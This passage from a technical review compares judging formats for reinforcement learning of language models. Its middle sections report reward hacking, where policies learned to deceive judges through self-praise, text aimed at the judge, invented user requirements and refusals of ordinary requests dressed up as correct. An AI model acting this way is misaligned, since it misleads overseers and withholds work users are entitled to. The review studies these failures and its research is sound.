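| Wins against siblings | 28 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against siblings, eight votes each | 224 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
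| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes each | 512 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Both kinds of win count beat the simpler rewards on every test. On MMLU-Redux, which tests knowledge, the simpler rewards made the policy worse than the starting model, while win counts without voting roughly preserved its score.

#### More judging or more opponents

Win counts use more comparisons, so the gain could have come from extra judging alone. Wang and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-parameter judges by giving the probability reward as many judge calls as the win counts. The judge repeated the comparison with the greedy answer, and the reward combined its verdicts. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 31.4 with a single call, 32.8 with majority voting, and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. Counting wins against siblings gave 36.4.

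Most of the gain therefore came from using different opponents, and only a little from judging more often. Repeated votes against one opponent show more reliably whether a response beats it, but they can't separate two responses that both clearly beat it, whereas opponents of varying quality can. Eight anchors allow nine different rewards, one for each number of wins from zero to eight.

The probabilities added little detail because the judge reasons before it answers and usually ends up nearly certain. Wang and colleagues found that a related pointwise judge, which also reasoned first, assigned a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 in 88% of cases, so its rewards were nearly binary.

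Eight or 16 anchors were enough for substantial gains, but results levelled off or fell slightly at 256, perhaps because many of the anchors were nearly the same. More votes per comparison also helped, with diminishing returns.

Verdicts on pairs of siblings can form circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Wang and colleagues turn the verdicts into a single ranking by accepting them from most to least lopsided and rejecting any that contradict the order built so far. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. Resolving circles helped somewhat, but the effect was smaller than the difference between win counts and the probability reward.

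Training took 8.2 hours with the scalar reward, 10.5 with the probability reward, 10.6 with anchors and 13.2 with siblings. Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter training time with anchors to generating them in advance. That is puzzling, because siblings need no separate generation and the anchor method makes more than twice as many comparisons at this group size. The timings may depend on how fully the software used the judges' computing capacity.

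### Old opponents or current ones

*Writing-Zero* considers reusing a good response from an earlier step as the reference for the next one, but decides against it. It argues that the policy improves so quickly that an old reference soon becomes too weak, and that comparisons with a weak reference hold back further learning, though it gives no measurements of this effect. Wang and colleagues give the opposite advice. They argue that opponents drawn from the current policy make the target move and training unstable, so it is better to keep the opponents fixed.

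Both can be right, depending on how far the policy improves. The Llama policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 27.4% to 39.4% after training with anchors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the trained policy would beat its starting model about 63% of the time. If the anchors came from a model about as strong as the starting model, the variance of each win-or-lose comparison would have fallen only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the anchors would still have been nearly as informative as at the start.

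By contrast, the policy in *Writing-Zero* began as a base model, and its score on the in-house test rose from 1.23 to 3.84 during training. Well before training ended, it would probably have beaten almost any response stored from its starting point. The argument against old references is weaker for the instruction-trained model. Its trained version won only 60% of human comparisons against the starting version, counting ties as half a win, so stored answers might have remained useful throughout training, unless the judge rated the differences as larger than people did.

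The most direct test is in RRC, where Wang and colleagues compared siblings with anchors in six settings that varied the policy, the size of the judge and whether the policy reasoned before answering. Without repeated votes, the anchor runs scored higher on average by 0.8 points on Arena-Hard v2, 1.2 on WildBench, 1.5 on MMLU-Redux and 1.9 on MATH-500. On AlpacaEval 2, each method won in three settings and the average difference was close to zero.

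The anchors' small advantage may come from their larger number of comparisons. When the judge voted eight times on each pair of siblings, the sibling runs roughly matched the anchor runs without votes. A fairer test would have compared anchors from a fixed policy with the same number of fresh responses from the current policy. Siblings still worked well as opponents in these runs, so any instability from the moving target was mild.

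Xu and colleagues partly answer the objection that old references become too weak, since a baseline chosen as the best of 30 samples takes longer to beat than a typical one. A set of anchors with a wide range of quality could also help, because the weaker anchors would separate responses early in training and the stronger ones later.

### Scores, pivots and all pairs in one setup

Aggarwal and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the judging format. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 real user requests with GRPO, using eight responses per request and the original Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. The runs differed only in whether the judge scored responses one at a time, in pairs that always included a random pivot, in all possible pairs, or in all possible groups of three. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and each response's reward was its average score over its comparisons.

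AlpacaEval 2 reports two win rates, one of which corrects for response length. Arena-Hard v2 has separate sets of hard prompts and creative writing tasks.

| Judging format | Judge calls for eight responses | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One at a time | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
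| Pairs with a pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Groups of three | at least 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs gave better results than separate scores on every measure. The difference on hard prompts was 3.2 points, well beyond the reported margins of error of about 0.8 points for each score. On creative writing, it was 2.3 points and the margins overlapped. These margins describe uncertainty in the test, and the comparison does not measure variation between training runs.

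The pivot format is a better test of whether comparison itself helps, because it needs only six more judge calls than separate scoring. It scored higher than separate scoring by 0.9 points on the length-corrected measure, 1.0 on hard prompts and 1.5 on creative writing. All three differences favor the pivot format, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

All-pairs judging also examines each response 14 times, while the pointwise judge scores it once. In the tests on stored responses, repeated scoring improved pointwise judges too. A run that averaged 14 separate pointwise scores for each response would show how much comparison adds beyond repetition. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute their result to using more computation for judging, which is more accurate than crediting one format.

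Using all pairs beats using a single pivot by 2.9 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, 2.2 on hard prompts and 0.8 on creative writing. Tournaments that approximate the full ranking with fewer comparisons, such as those in *ArenaRL*, could improve on the single pivot by at most this much here. A tournament that kept most of this gain with 20 or 30 comparisons would be useful for hard prompts but would make little difference to creative writing.

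Comparisons did not remove the incentive to write longer responses. Correcting for length lowered the win rate by 6.1 points for the policy trained on separate scores, 5.3 for the all-pairs policy and 1.7 for the starting model, so the first two policies had apparently gained some of their wins by writing longer responses. The correction lowered the pivot policy's win rate by only 1.8 points, but this exception would need to be replicated.

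Training with Skywork-Reward-V2, a larger scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, gave a length-corrected win rate of 43.0, above the 40.1 from the small model's separate scores and close to the 43.9 from its comparisons. But on hard prompts it gave only 6.0, against 8.5 for all-pairs judging. Athene-RM, another scalar reward model of the same size, gave the best creative writing score of all, 15.8, but lowered the score on hard prompts from 6.4 to 4.3.

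## Experiments: both formats tested against a gold-standard judge

In most of the writing experiments, another language model scored the final policies, and that model could share weaknesses with the judge used in training. To expose this problem, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained small judges to imitate a much stronger one, rewarded policies with the small judges' verdicts, and had the stronger judge score the results. With both pointwise and pairwise judging, some policies learned to deceive the stronger judge as well.

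### One strong judge and its imitators

The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that writes out visible reasoning before it answers. It scored responses from various other models from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues used these to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of these judges output a score immediately. Others reason first, and were trained to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. A round of GRPO then mainly taught them to finish their verdicts properly, which cut the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

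The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the pointwise runs, their reward was the judge's expected score. At intervals during training, the small judge and the gold-standard judge both scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The judges' instructions already included a warning to give very low marks to responses written to manipulate the score.

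### Full marks from the small judge

Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell steeply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

Expected scores therefore didn't prevent saturation or reward hacking. They can't go above 9, and they cluster just below it once the judge is nearly certain that responses deserve a 9. They also preserve the judge's mistakes, since a bad response that the judge confidently rates 9 has an expected score close to 9. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on written scores for comparison, so expected scores may have delayed saturation, or sped up the hacking by giving GRPO small differences to magnify.

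Two other remedies also failed. A KL penalty left the pattern unchanged at all four strengths tested. Giving the judge criteria written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt made it more accurate, but the policies still exploited it.

With reasoning judges, the training reward again approached 9, but this time the gold-standard score rose too. It climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the policies had discovered a way to raise it.

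The Llama policy had learned to mislead the judge. It declined ordinary requests and surrounded the refusal with text that made refusing look correct. One prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy wrote no essay, but gpt-oss-120b gave the response a 9. The researchers read 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout. They then rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, without success.

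### Why the stronger judge fell for it

The small judges' accuracy does not explain which policies scored well with the gold-standard judge. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on stored responses (100 is perfect) and the direction of the policies' gold-standard scores late in training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard score late in training |
|---|---|---|
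| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Rises |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet the policies trained with them ended up at opposite extremes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a small judge needs access to the stronger judge's reasoning to be effective. A less flattering explanation is that a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also acquire its weaknesses, so outputs that mislead the small judge would also mislead the large one. Judges trained without distillation may have had different weaknesses, so gpt-oss-120b could detect the outputs that exploited them.

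Policies also did better when their judge reasoned more. Those trained with a judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict showed more reward hacking than those whose judge wrote about 200, and neither group performed as well as the policies whose judge wrote nearly 1,000. Judge size mattered too, since even a distilled reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters produced policies whose gold-standard scores eventually declined. Both results fit either explanation, because a judge that reasons more, or has more capacity, can imitate gpt-oss-120b more closely.

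Only low scores from the gold-standard judge are informative, because a high score can come from either good writing or successful deception. A low score shows that a policy trained to score well with one judge did not score well with a better one.

### Pairwise judges

The pairwise runs used the same procedure on a smaller scale, with Qwen3-8B as the only judge model and Llama-3.1-8B as the only policy. The trained judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of stored pairs when it reasoned first and on 90.0% when it did not. Each response's reward was its win rate against the seven other responses to the same prompt, and comparisons with GPT-4o were used to track progress.

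The results followed the same pattern as with pointwise judging. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge won more and more comparisons according to that judge but did badly according to gpt-oss-120b. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well according to both its own judge and gpt-oss-120b.

It also did so by misleading them. Like the pointwise policy, it praised its own work and included text aimed at the judge. Unlike that policy, it also misrepresented what the user had asked for, in ways that suited its own response and made the competing one seem incomplete. GPT-4.1, which judged the policy on a separate benchmark, tended to accept these invented requirements as the user's own.

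Making the competing response look worse can raise the reward only when the judge compares two responses, so this is a weakness of the pairwise format itself. Training against siblings may also have made the trick stronger, because once every sibling uses it, a response needs a more persuasive version to win. If a pointwise judge already gives a response using a trick a 9, a more persuasive version can raise the reward very little, although GRPO can still magnify the small differences that remain.

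### The benchmark scores

The benchmark was Arena-Hard-V2, which has 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard prompts, many of them on software or mathematics. GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. A score of 50 means the model is level with the baseline. The usual scores are statistically corrected for style features such as length and formatting. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, is included for comparison.

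| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 appeared to match o3. The two trained policies are within each other's margin of error on creative writing, but the pairwise policy leads by 47 points on hard prompts. Correcting for style lowers the pairwise policy's scores by 8 and 11 points and raises the pointwise policy's by 4 and 5, so some of the pairwise policy's wins apparently came from length or formatting.

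These scores mostly measure how well each policy deceived GPT-4.1. Neither policy had trained against that model, so the deception carried over to a new judge, as well as to new prompts and, for the pointwise policy, a new format. Its success varied with the starting model, however, and the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies trained with pointwise reasoning judges did not reach similar benchmark scores.

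### What the gap says about format

The 47-point gap doesn't establish that pairwise training produces a more deceptive policy, because the pointwise judge had 4 billion parameters and the pairwise judge had 8 billion. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama with an 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge, but their benchmark tables omit that policy. They tried only one pairwise setup with a reasoning judge because pairwise training took about six times as long. In a repeat run, the policy might have learned a different trick.

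The difference in judge size could push the result either way. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested 12 combinations of policy and judge on questions with known answers. Policies fooled more accurate judges less deeply, and within a model family the larger judge was more resistant. This suggests that the 8-billion-parameter judge should have been harder to fool. But a policy that fools a better judge may have found a trick that also works on other strong judges. The paper's judges did not reason and scored one response at a time, so its findings may not apply to a reasoning judge that compares pairs.

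The benchmark also resembles pairwise training more than pointwise training. GPT-4.1 picks the better of two responses, the same setup in which the pairwise policy learned to discredit its competitor. A benchmark that scored each response alone might have shown a smaller gap. The gold-standard results can't show whether it would, because gpt-oss-120b gave the pointwise policies absolute scores but compared the pairwise policies' responses with GPT-4o's, so the two sets of numbers are on different scales.

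The best-supported conclusion is that neither format prevented reward hacking. In both, training with a non-reasoning judge produced responses that the gold-standard judge rated poorly, and training with a distilled reasoning judge produced responses that deceived the gold-standard judge. The gold-standard score depended more visibly on whether and how the training judge had learned to reason than on whether it scored one response or compared two.

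### Checking judges against known answers

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can use them to measure how far a stronger judge can be misled. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B to answer school mathematics problems, using its own pointwise verdicts as the reward. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to make more convincing. Its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

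Judges that weren't used in training also accepted many wrong answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of them before training and 77% afterwards. Together with its acceptance rate for correct answers, this implies that its overall approval rate rose from about 65% to 80%. If Qwen3-14B had been the gold-standard judge, the experiment would have shown a clear improvement where there was none. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

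Changing the procedure worked far better than changing the judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to it first, it still accepted 72%. The wrong answers had evidently been influencing the judge's own calculation.

Arena-Hard-V2 uses a similar safeguard on hard prompts by making GPT-4.1 write its own answer before it judges the two responses. This may partly explain why the pointwise policy did so much worse there than on creative writing, although an unjustified refusal is also easier to recognize when the question has a definite answer. The safeguard did not stop the pairwise policy. Writing an answer first does little to protect a judge that then accepts a false account of what the user wanted.

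### Comparisons that reward the wrong difference

Few other experiments change the judging format and then check the policy against something independent of the training judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports one of the most direct tests, a negative result, in an appendix. The researchers showed a judge two solutions from the same policy and gave the preferred one a reward of 1 and the other 0. They expected this format to be harder to exploit, because a correct solution might keep the judge from accepting a wrong one.

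Instead, the policy exploited the pairwise reward faster than it exploited a baseline reward from a judge that assessed one solution at a time, with the same amount of judging in both cases. Comparison trained the policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but those preferences depended partly on things other than correctness. The test used known answers as its standard, so there was no stronger judge for the policy to deceive.

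Forced choices are a likely explanation. If a policy solves 80% of problems, two independent solutions are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Correctness can't decide the winner in those 68% of pairs, so the reward depends entirely on other features. The share grows as the policy improves, reaching 82% at an accuracy of 90%. A pointwise judge asked only whether a solution is correct could give both solutions the same verdict. Essays seldom tie this way, because two acceptable essays can still differ in quality, so comparison may do less harm in open-ended writing than in mathematics.

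### A second judge for research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* reports results more favourable to comparisons. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge in every format. After 600 steps, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had not been used in training, scored the resulting policies.

The table covers three of the five pointwise rewards. One uses a single overall score, and the other two use a score for each criterion but normalize those scores differently. In the tournaments, siblings compete in pairs in knockout rounds and earn a point for each win.

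| Training reward | Score from the training judge | Score from the unseen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| One overall score | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| Score per criterion, normalized after adding | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| Score per criterion, normalized before adding | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| Knockout tournament, run once | 42.40 | 38.64 |
| Knockout tournament, run three times | 52.28 | 38.71 |
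| Knockout tournament, run four times | 46.33 | 43.06 |

Both judges ranked the all-pairs policy above every pointwise policy. It led the best pointwise policy by 3.5 points with the training judge and by 2.0 with the unseen judge. Among the pointwise policies, the one that the training judge rated highest was the one that the unseen judge rated lowest, which suggests that it had adapted to the training judge.

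Comparisons do not owe their advantage to extra judging. A single knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven judge calls, while giving each response an overall score takes eight, yet the unseen judge rated the policy trained with the tournament higher than any pointwise policy. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, the all-pairs policy scored 51.7 and the pointwise policies scored between 48.2 and 50.6.

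By the training judge's scores, the all-pairs policy lost its lead later in training. After 1,100 steps it scored 50.6, against 50.7 for separate criteria with the better of the two normalization methods. The policy trained on one overall score had fallen back to the starting model's level. The unseen judge scored only earlier versions of the policies, so its results don't show whether the all-pairs policy kept a lead on an independent measure.

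The unseen judge is also a weaker check than gpt-oss-120b was meant to be, because it is not clearly stronger than the training judge and belongs to the same model family. Each result comes from a single training run, and the tournament scores vary erratically with the number of repeats, so differences of a few points may be chance. Training took 89 hours with all pairs, compared with an average of 11 hours with pointwise rewards.

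Training settings can matter as much as format. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) compares two reward models, one that scores several responses together and one that scores each response separately, by using them to train a policy that answers questions about images. Two of the four single-response runs ended in reward hacking. In one, the policy answered every question with a string of exclamation marks. In the other, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty brought the hallucination rate down to 38.5%, though the quality of open-ended answers stayed below the starting model's. These failures were crude enough to make the policy visibly worse at its task, so benchmarks revealed them without a gold-standard judge.

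In the format comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues, stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, also scored the policies. Every policy scored below 16 on Arena-Hard-V2, far below the two deceptive policies, so none of them probably found a comparable trick. Their training runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, which is about when the deceptive strategies took hold in the pointwise runs with reasoning judges.

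## Experiments: grading against a reference answer

In Zhou's experiment, the judge approved more and more of the policy's solutions while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. A reference answer should prevent this, because the judge only has to check whether a solution's final answer matches the reference, not whether its argument is sound. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer should therefore get no reward.

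A judge that grades against a reference may reject a correct response that puts the answer differently, and it may reward one that repeats a mistake in the reference or merely copies its wording. Grading against a reference also gives no extra reward for a better response, whereas comparison with a stored opponent does. These problems are minor when the answer is a number, but they grow as answers become longer and more open-ended.

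### How much a reference helps the judge

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question has a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every response. AI judges assessed each response on its own, with and without the reference answer.

| Judge | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference | Reward gap without reference | Reward gap with reference |
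|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 94.0% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 73.1% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, translate them into what a policy would experience. Suppose the judge accepts a correct response with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, being right is worth t − f on average. Half of the responses are correct, so

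$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{t+(1-f)}{2},\qquad t-f=2\cdot\text{accuracy}-1.$$

A judge that guesses has a gap of zero, so its rewards don't train the policy to answer correctly. For Qwen3-8B, the reference answer raises the gap from 0.52 to 0.88.

On these questions, giving the judge a reference helped more than using a much larger judge. Qwen3-1.7B with the reference was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it (80.2%). But a reference only helps if the judge can compare answers against it. Llama-3.2-1B scored about 44% with or without the reference, which is worse than guessing and probably means that many of its verdicts were unusable.

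The benefit of a reference answer is smaller for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 judges choose the better response in pairs that people had already compared. The judges agreed with people on 73.7% of pairs without a reference and on 79.1% when they saw an answer written by GPT-4o. Weak judges gained most. Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B's fell slightly.

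Much of the gain depended on telling the judge how to use the reference. Two older prompts that included the same GPT-4o answers but gave little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. The better prompt has the judge check facts against the reference, compare how closely each response matches it, and mark down anything that goes beyond it. The last instruction discourages padding but also penalizes useful content that the reference lacks.

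### Correct answers that the judge rejects

Judges often reject a correct answer because it looks different from the reference. Yan and colleagues found that this commonly happens when a response lists values in a different order or leaves a formula unsimplified. GPT-4o correctly graded 94.8% of numerical answers overall, but only 87.1% of those with several values. It correctly graded 78.1% of equations.

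The policy can learn which form the judge accepts. This does no harm if the policy only learns to simplify a formula, but it could also learn to leave out good explanations. Suppose the reference for the Moon question says only that the Moon turns once per orbit, and a response explains how the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's rotation until its period matched that of the orbit. A strict judge could give that response a lower score even though it is correct and arguably better, and the policy would then give such explanations less often.

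Using several references can help a little. Shi and colleagues ran the judge separately with references from different models and took a majority vote, which raised agreement with people from 78.2% to 78.9% on four of their datasets. When the prompt showed the judge three references at once, agreement was 75% to 76%, lower than with a single reference.

Judges with a reference also accept some wrong answers. For a harder test, Yan and colleagues selected 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these, 709 were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The best judges reached 87.9% accuracy. Qwen3-32B reached only 71.8%, but it was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the test.

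Aggarwal and colleagues measured how such errors affect training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers, all of which compared the policy's answers with references. One of the two problem sets had mostly numerical answers, while the other required equations, matrices and similar objects. The table gives the average score over mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Checker | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex answers |
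|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The checkers hardly differed when the answers were numbers. On complex answers, training with the small verifier made the policy worse, and the policy's score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 12.5 to 0.4. Yet this verifier had agreed with people on 83% of a set of disputed cases, against 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rule-based program agreed on only 6% (the researchers had chosen cases where it conflicted with another judge), but it still trained a better policy than the small verifier. The policy may have found ways of writing answers that the small verifier would accept and the program would not, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not examine what it had learned.

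Yan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with five checkers. The checkers that did well on the team's benchmark produced larger gains, and weak ones could make the policy worse.

### Errors in the reference itself

A wrong reference does the most damage when the policy sometimes makes the same mistake. Suppose the stored answer to the Moon question is that the Moon does not turn. If all eight responses in a group are correct, the judge rejects them all, the rewards are equal and the policy does not change. If one response repeats the mistake, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each correct response −0.38. References written by language models are risky because models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes.

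Shi and colleagues tested how much the quality of the reference matters by giving the judge, Llama-3.1-70B, references from different models. Its agreement with people was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the weak model Tulu-2-7B, 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. Poor references therefore made almost no difference on average, though faulty ones could still have misled the judge in some cases.

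Having people correct the reference answers helped even a strong judge. On a set of deliberately misleading response pairs, GPT-4o chose correctly in 85.4% of cases without a reference, 86.8% with a reference it had written itself, and 88.4% when people had edited its references.

Mistakes can also spread from the question to the standard for grading it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its science data, a question about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". A model wrote a grading checklist for this question, and one of its important criteria is that the response explain how immulcifiers affect solubility. A response that objected to the word could lose credit for doing so.

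### Rewarding shared words

Counting the words a response shares with a reference takes the least computation of any way to compare them, and it rewards imitation directly. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used word overlap as one of several rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B. The model solved 43.4% of school mathematics problems before training. It solved between 41.7% and 46.2% after training on word overlap, and between 61.2% and 63.0% after training with a language model as the judge, depending on the training algorithm. Su and colleagues suggest that a correct solution gets a lower overlap score because it needs words that the short reference doesn't contain.

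A stricter rule, which checks whether the reference appears in the response, worked better at first, at 56.5% to 58.5%. But when Su and colleagues increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy with this rule on a test of college subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with a judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. The decline looks like reward hacking. For example, the policy could have satisfied the rule by listing several possible answers, but it isn't clear from the published results whether it did.

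Word overlap did poorly on open-ended requests too. In the training runs by Shi and colleagues, a policy rewarded for sharing words and phrases with the reference won 56.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while one rewarded by a judge given the same references won 73.1%.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and probabilities

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* mainly compares ways to turn the judge's verdict into a number. The judge receives the question, an expert's reference answer and only the last line of the response, and outputs whether the two answers match. The policy therefore can't influence the verdict with a persuasive argument, but the judge also can't detect faulty reasoning that led to the right answer.

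A binary reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The alternative is a soft reward like the one in Pairwise-RL. Here, the soft reward is the probability that the judge assigns to a match.

Su and colleagues compared the two with three training algorithms and two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the larger judge's verdicts. The mathematics problems came from Chinese schools. The other questions were multiple-choice questions from college exams in at least 48 subjects, with the wrong options removed. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

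| Algorithm and judge | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, probability | College subjects, binary | College subjects, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

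In mathematics, the choice made almost no difference. Su and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers are easy to match, so the judge's probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. In the college subjects, experts' answers vary more in wording, which makes matches harder to judge. Probabilities gave gains of about two to four points there with two of the algorithms, but none with the third.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test answers, so the scores may partly reflect the policies' adaptation to its grading tendencies. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which is reassuring, though two judges given the same reference can still make the same mistake.

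The size of the untrained judge also mattered. Training with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge gave 62.7% in mathematics, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. Training the small judge on the larger one's verdicts eliminated this difference.

### A score from 1 to 10, with and without a reference

The experiment by Gunjal and colleagues comes closest to varying only the reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 to 10. It rated overall quality directly in one run, and how well the response compared with a reference answer in the other.

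On 1,000 conversations held out from training, the policy trained on direct scores earned 23.9% of the available credit and the policy trained on reference-guided scores earned 31.7%. The policy earned 35.9% when trained with a checklist that a model derived from the reference, and 32.0% when the checklist was written without the reference.

The 7.8-point gain probably arose because HealthBench rewards specific medical content. A reference answer gives the judge the warnings and recommendations that a good answer contains, which a judge that scores directly has to supply itself. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test answers, but this gave neither policy an obvious advantage.

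The references were more useful as a grading standard than as text to copy. Training the model to reproduce the experts' answers word for word gave only 20.4%, less than training with either kind of score. The grading instructions describe the reference as a high-quality benchmark, but they don't specify how to score a response that is better than the reference or whether one that only equals it deserves a 10.

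### References for open-ended requests

The training experiment by Shi and colleagues covers general requests, from coding to creative writing. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 of them for about $40. The policy first learned to imitate these answers. It then wrote five new responses to each request, and a frozen copy of the same model judged all ten pairs. The best and worst responses to each request formed a pair for a second round of training by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

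Both versions of the judge had already learned from the references by imitation, but only one could also see the reference while comparing responses. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers, corrected for length on AlpacaEval.

| Judge in the second round | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
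| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge the reference answer added about five points in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Qwen on Arena-Hard, the gain was 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the second round's benefit came without the reference, but adding it made an 8-billion-parameter model about as useful a judge of its own responses as a reward model trained on preference data. The reference helped especially in coding and mathematics, where it can settle whether an answer is right. It helped Qwen less on creative tasks.

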